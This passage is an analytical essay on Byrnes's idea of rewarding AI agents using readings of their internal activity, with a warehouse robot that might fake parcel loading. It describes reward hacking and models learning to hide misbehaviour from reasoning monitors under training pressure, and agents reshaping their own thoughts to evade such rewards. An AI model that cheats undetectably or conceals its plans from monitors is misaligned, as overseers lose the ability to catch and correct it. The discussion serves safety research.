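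Byrnes bases a possible solution on people, who often avoid harming others even when nobody would find out. On this account, part of the human brain's reward depends on what a person is thinking, so believing that a distant friend is suffering is unpleasant in itself. The brain learns to recognise other people from real encounters. When they are absent, it keeps using what it learned but doesn't update it, so people don't gradually learn to ignore the suffering of absent friends.

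A comparable reward for the warehouse robot would use measurements of its internal activity. The robot would lose points when it planned to scan a parcel without loading it, whether or not anyone would have noticed.

One objection is that the same argument applies to any reward based on an imperfect reading of an agent's thoughts, because training will favour the dishonest plans that the reading misses. Byrnes accepts that this is true of at least some such rewards. Brennan and colleagues cite experimental evidence from Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. When the pressure was strong enough, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it. Internal activity might be harder to disguise than written reasoning, but the incentive to disguise it would be the same.

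An agent could also satisfy such a reward by controlling its own thoughts. If it loses points when it thinks about disappointed customers, it can avoid thinking about them, or come to believe that they don't mind. People sometimes do this when they dehumanise others, so the human example doesn't show that the method is reliable.

The proposal is also far from usable. It would require code that identifies what an agent's thoughts are about, inside a system that learned its own concepts. Byrnes considers designing such rewards an open research problem, and has strong doubts about whether one natural candidate, a reward based on imagined approval from others, would work in an advanced AI system.

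Byrnes is right that a reward based only on behaviour can't distinguish honest success from cheating that leaves no trace. That doesn't mean every agent trained on such a reward will scheme, since scheming also depends on what the agent learned before and how often it finds chances to cheat. For now, thought-reading is safer as a test than as part of the reward. If the designer keeps the measurement out of the reward, training doesn't directly teach the agent to defeat it. Someone still has to act on the results, though, and if the designer keeps retraining the agent until the warnings stop, it may again learn to hide its plans.
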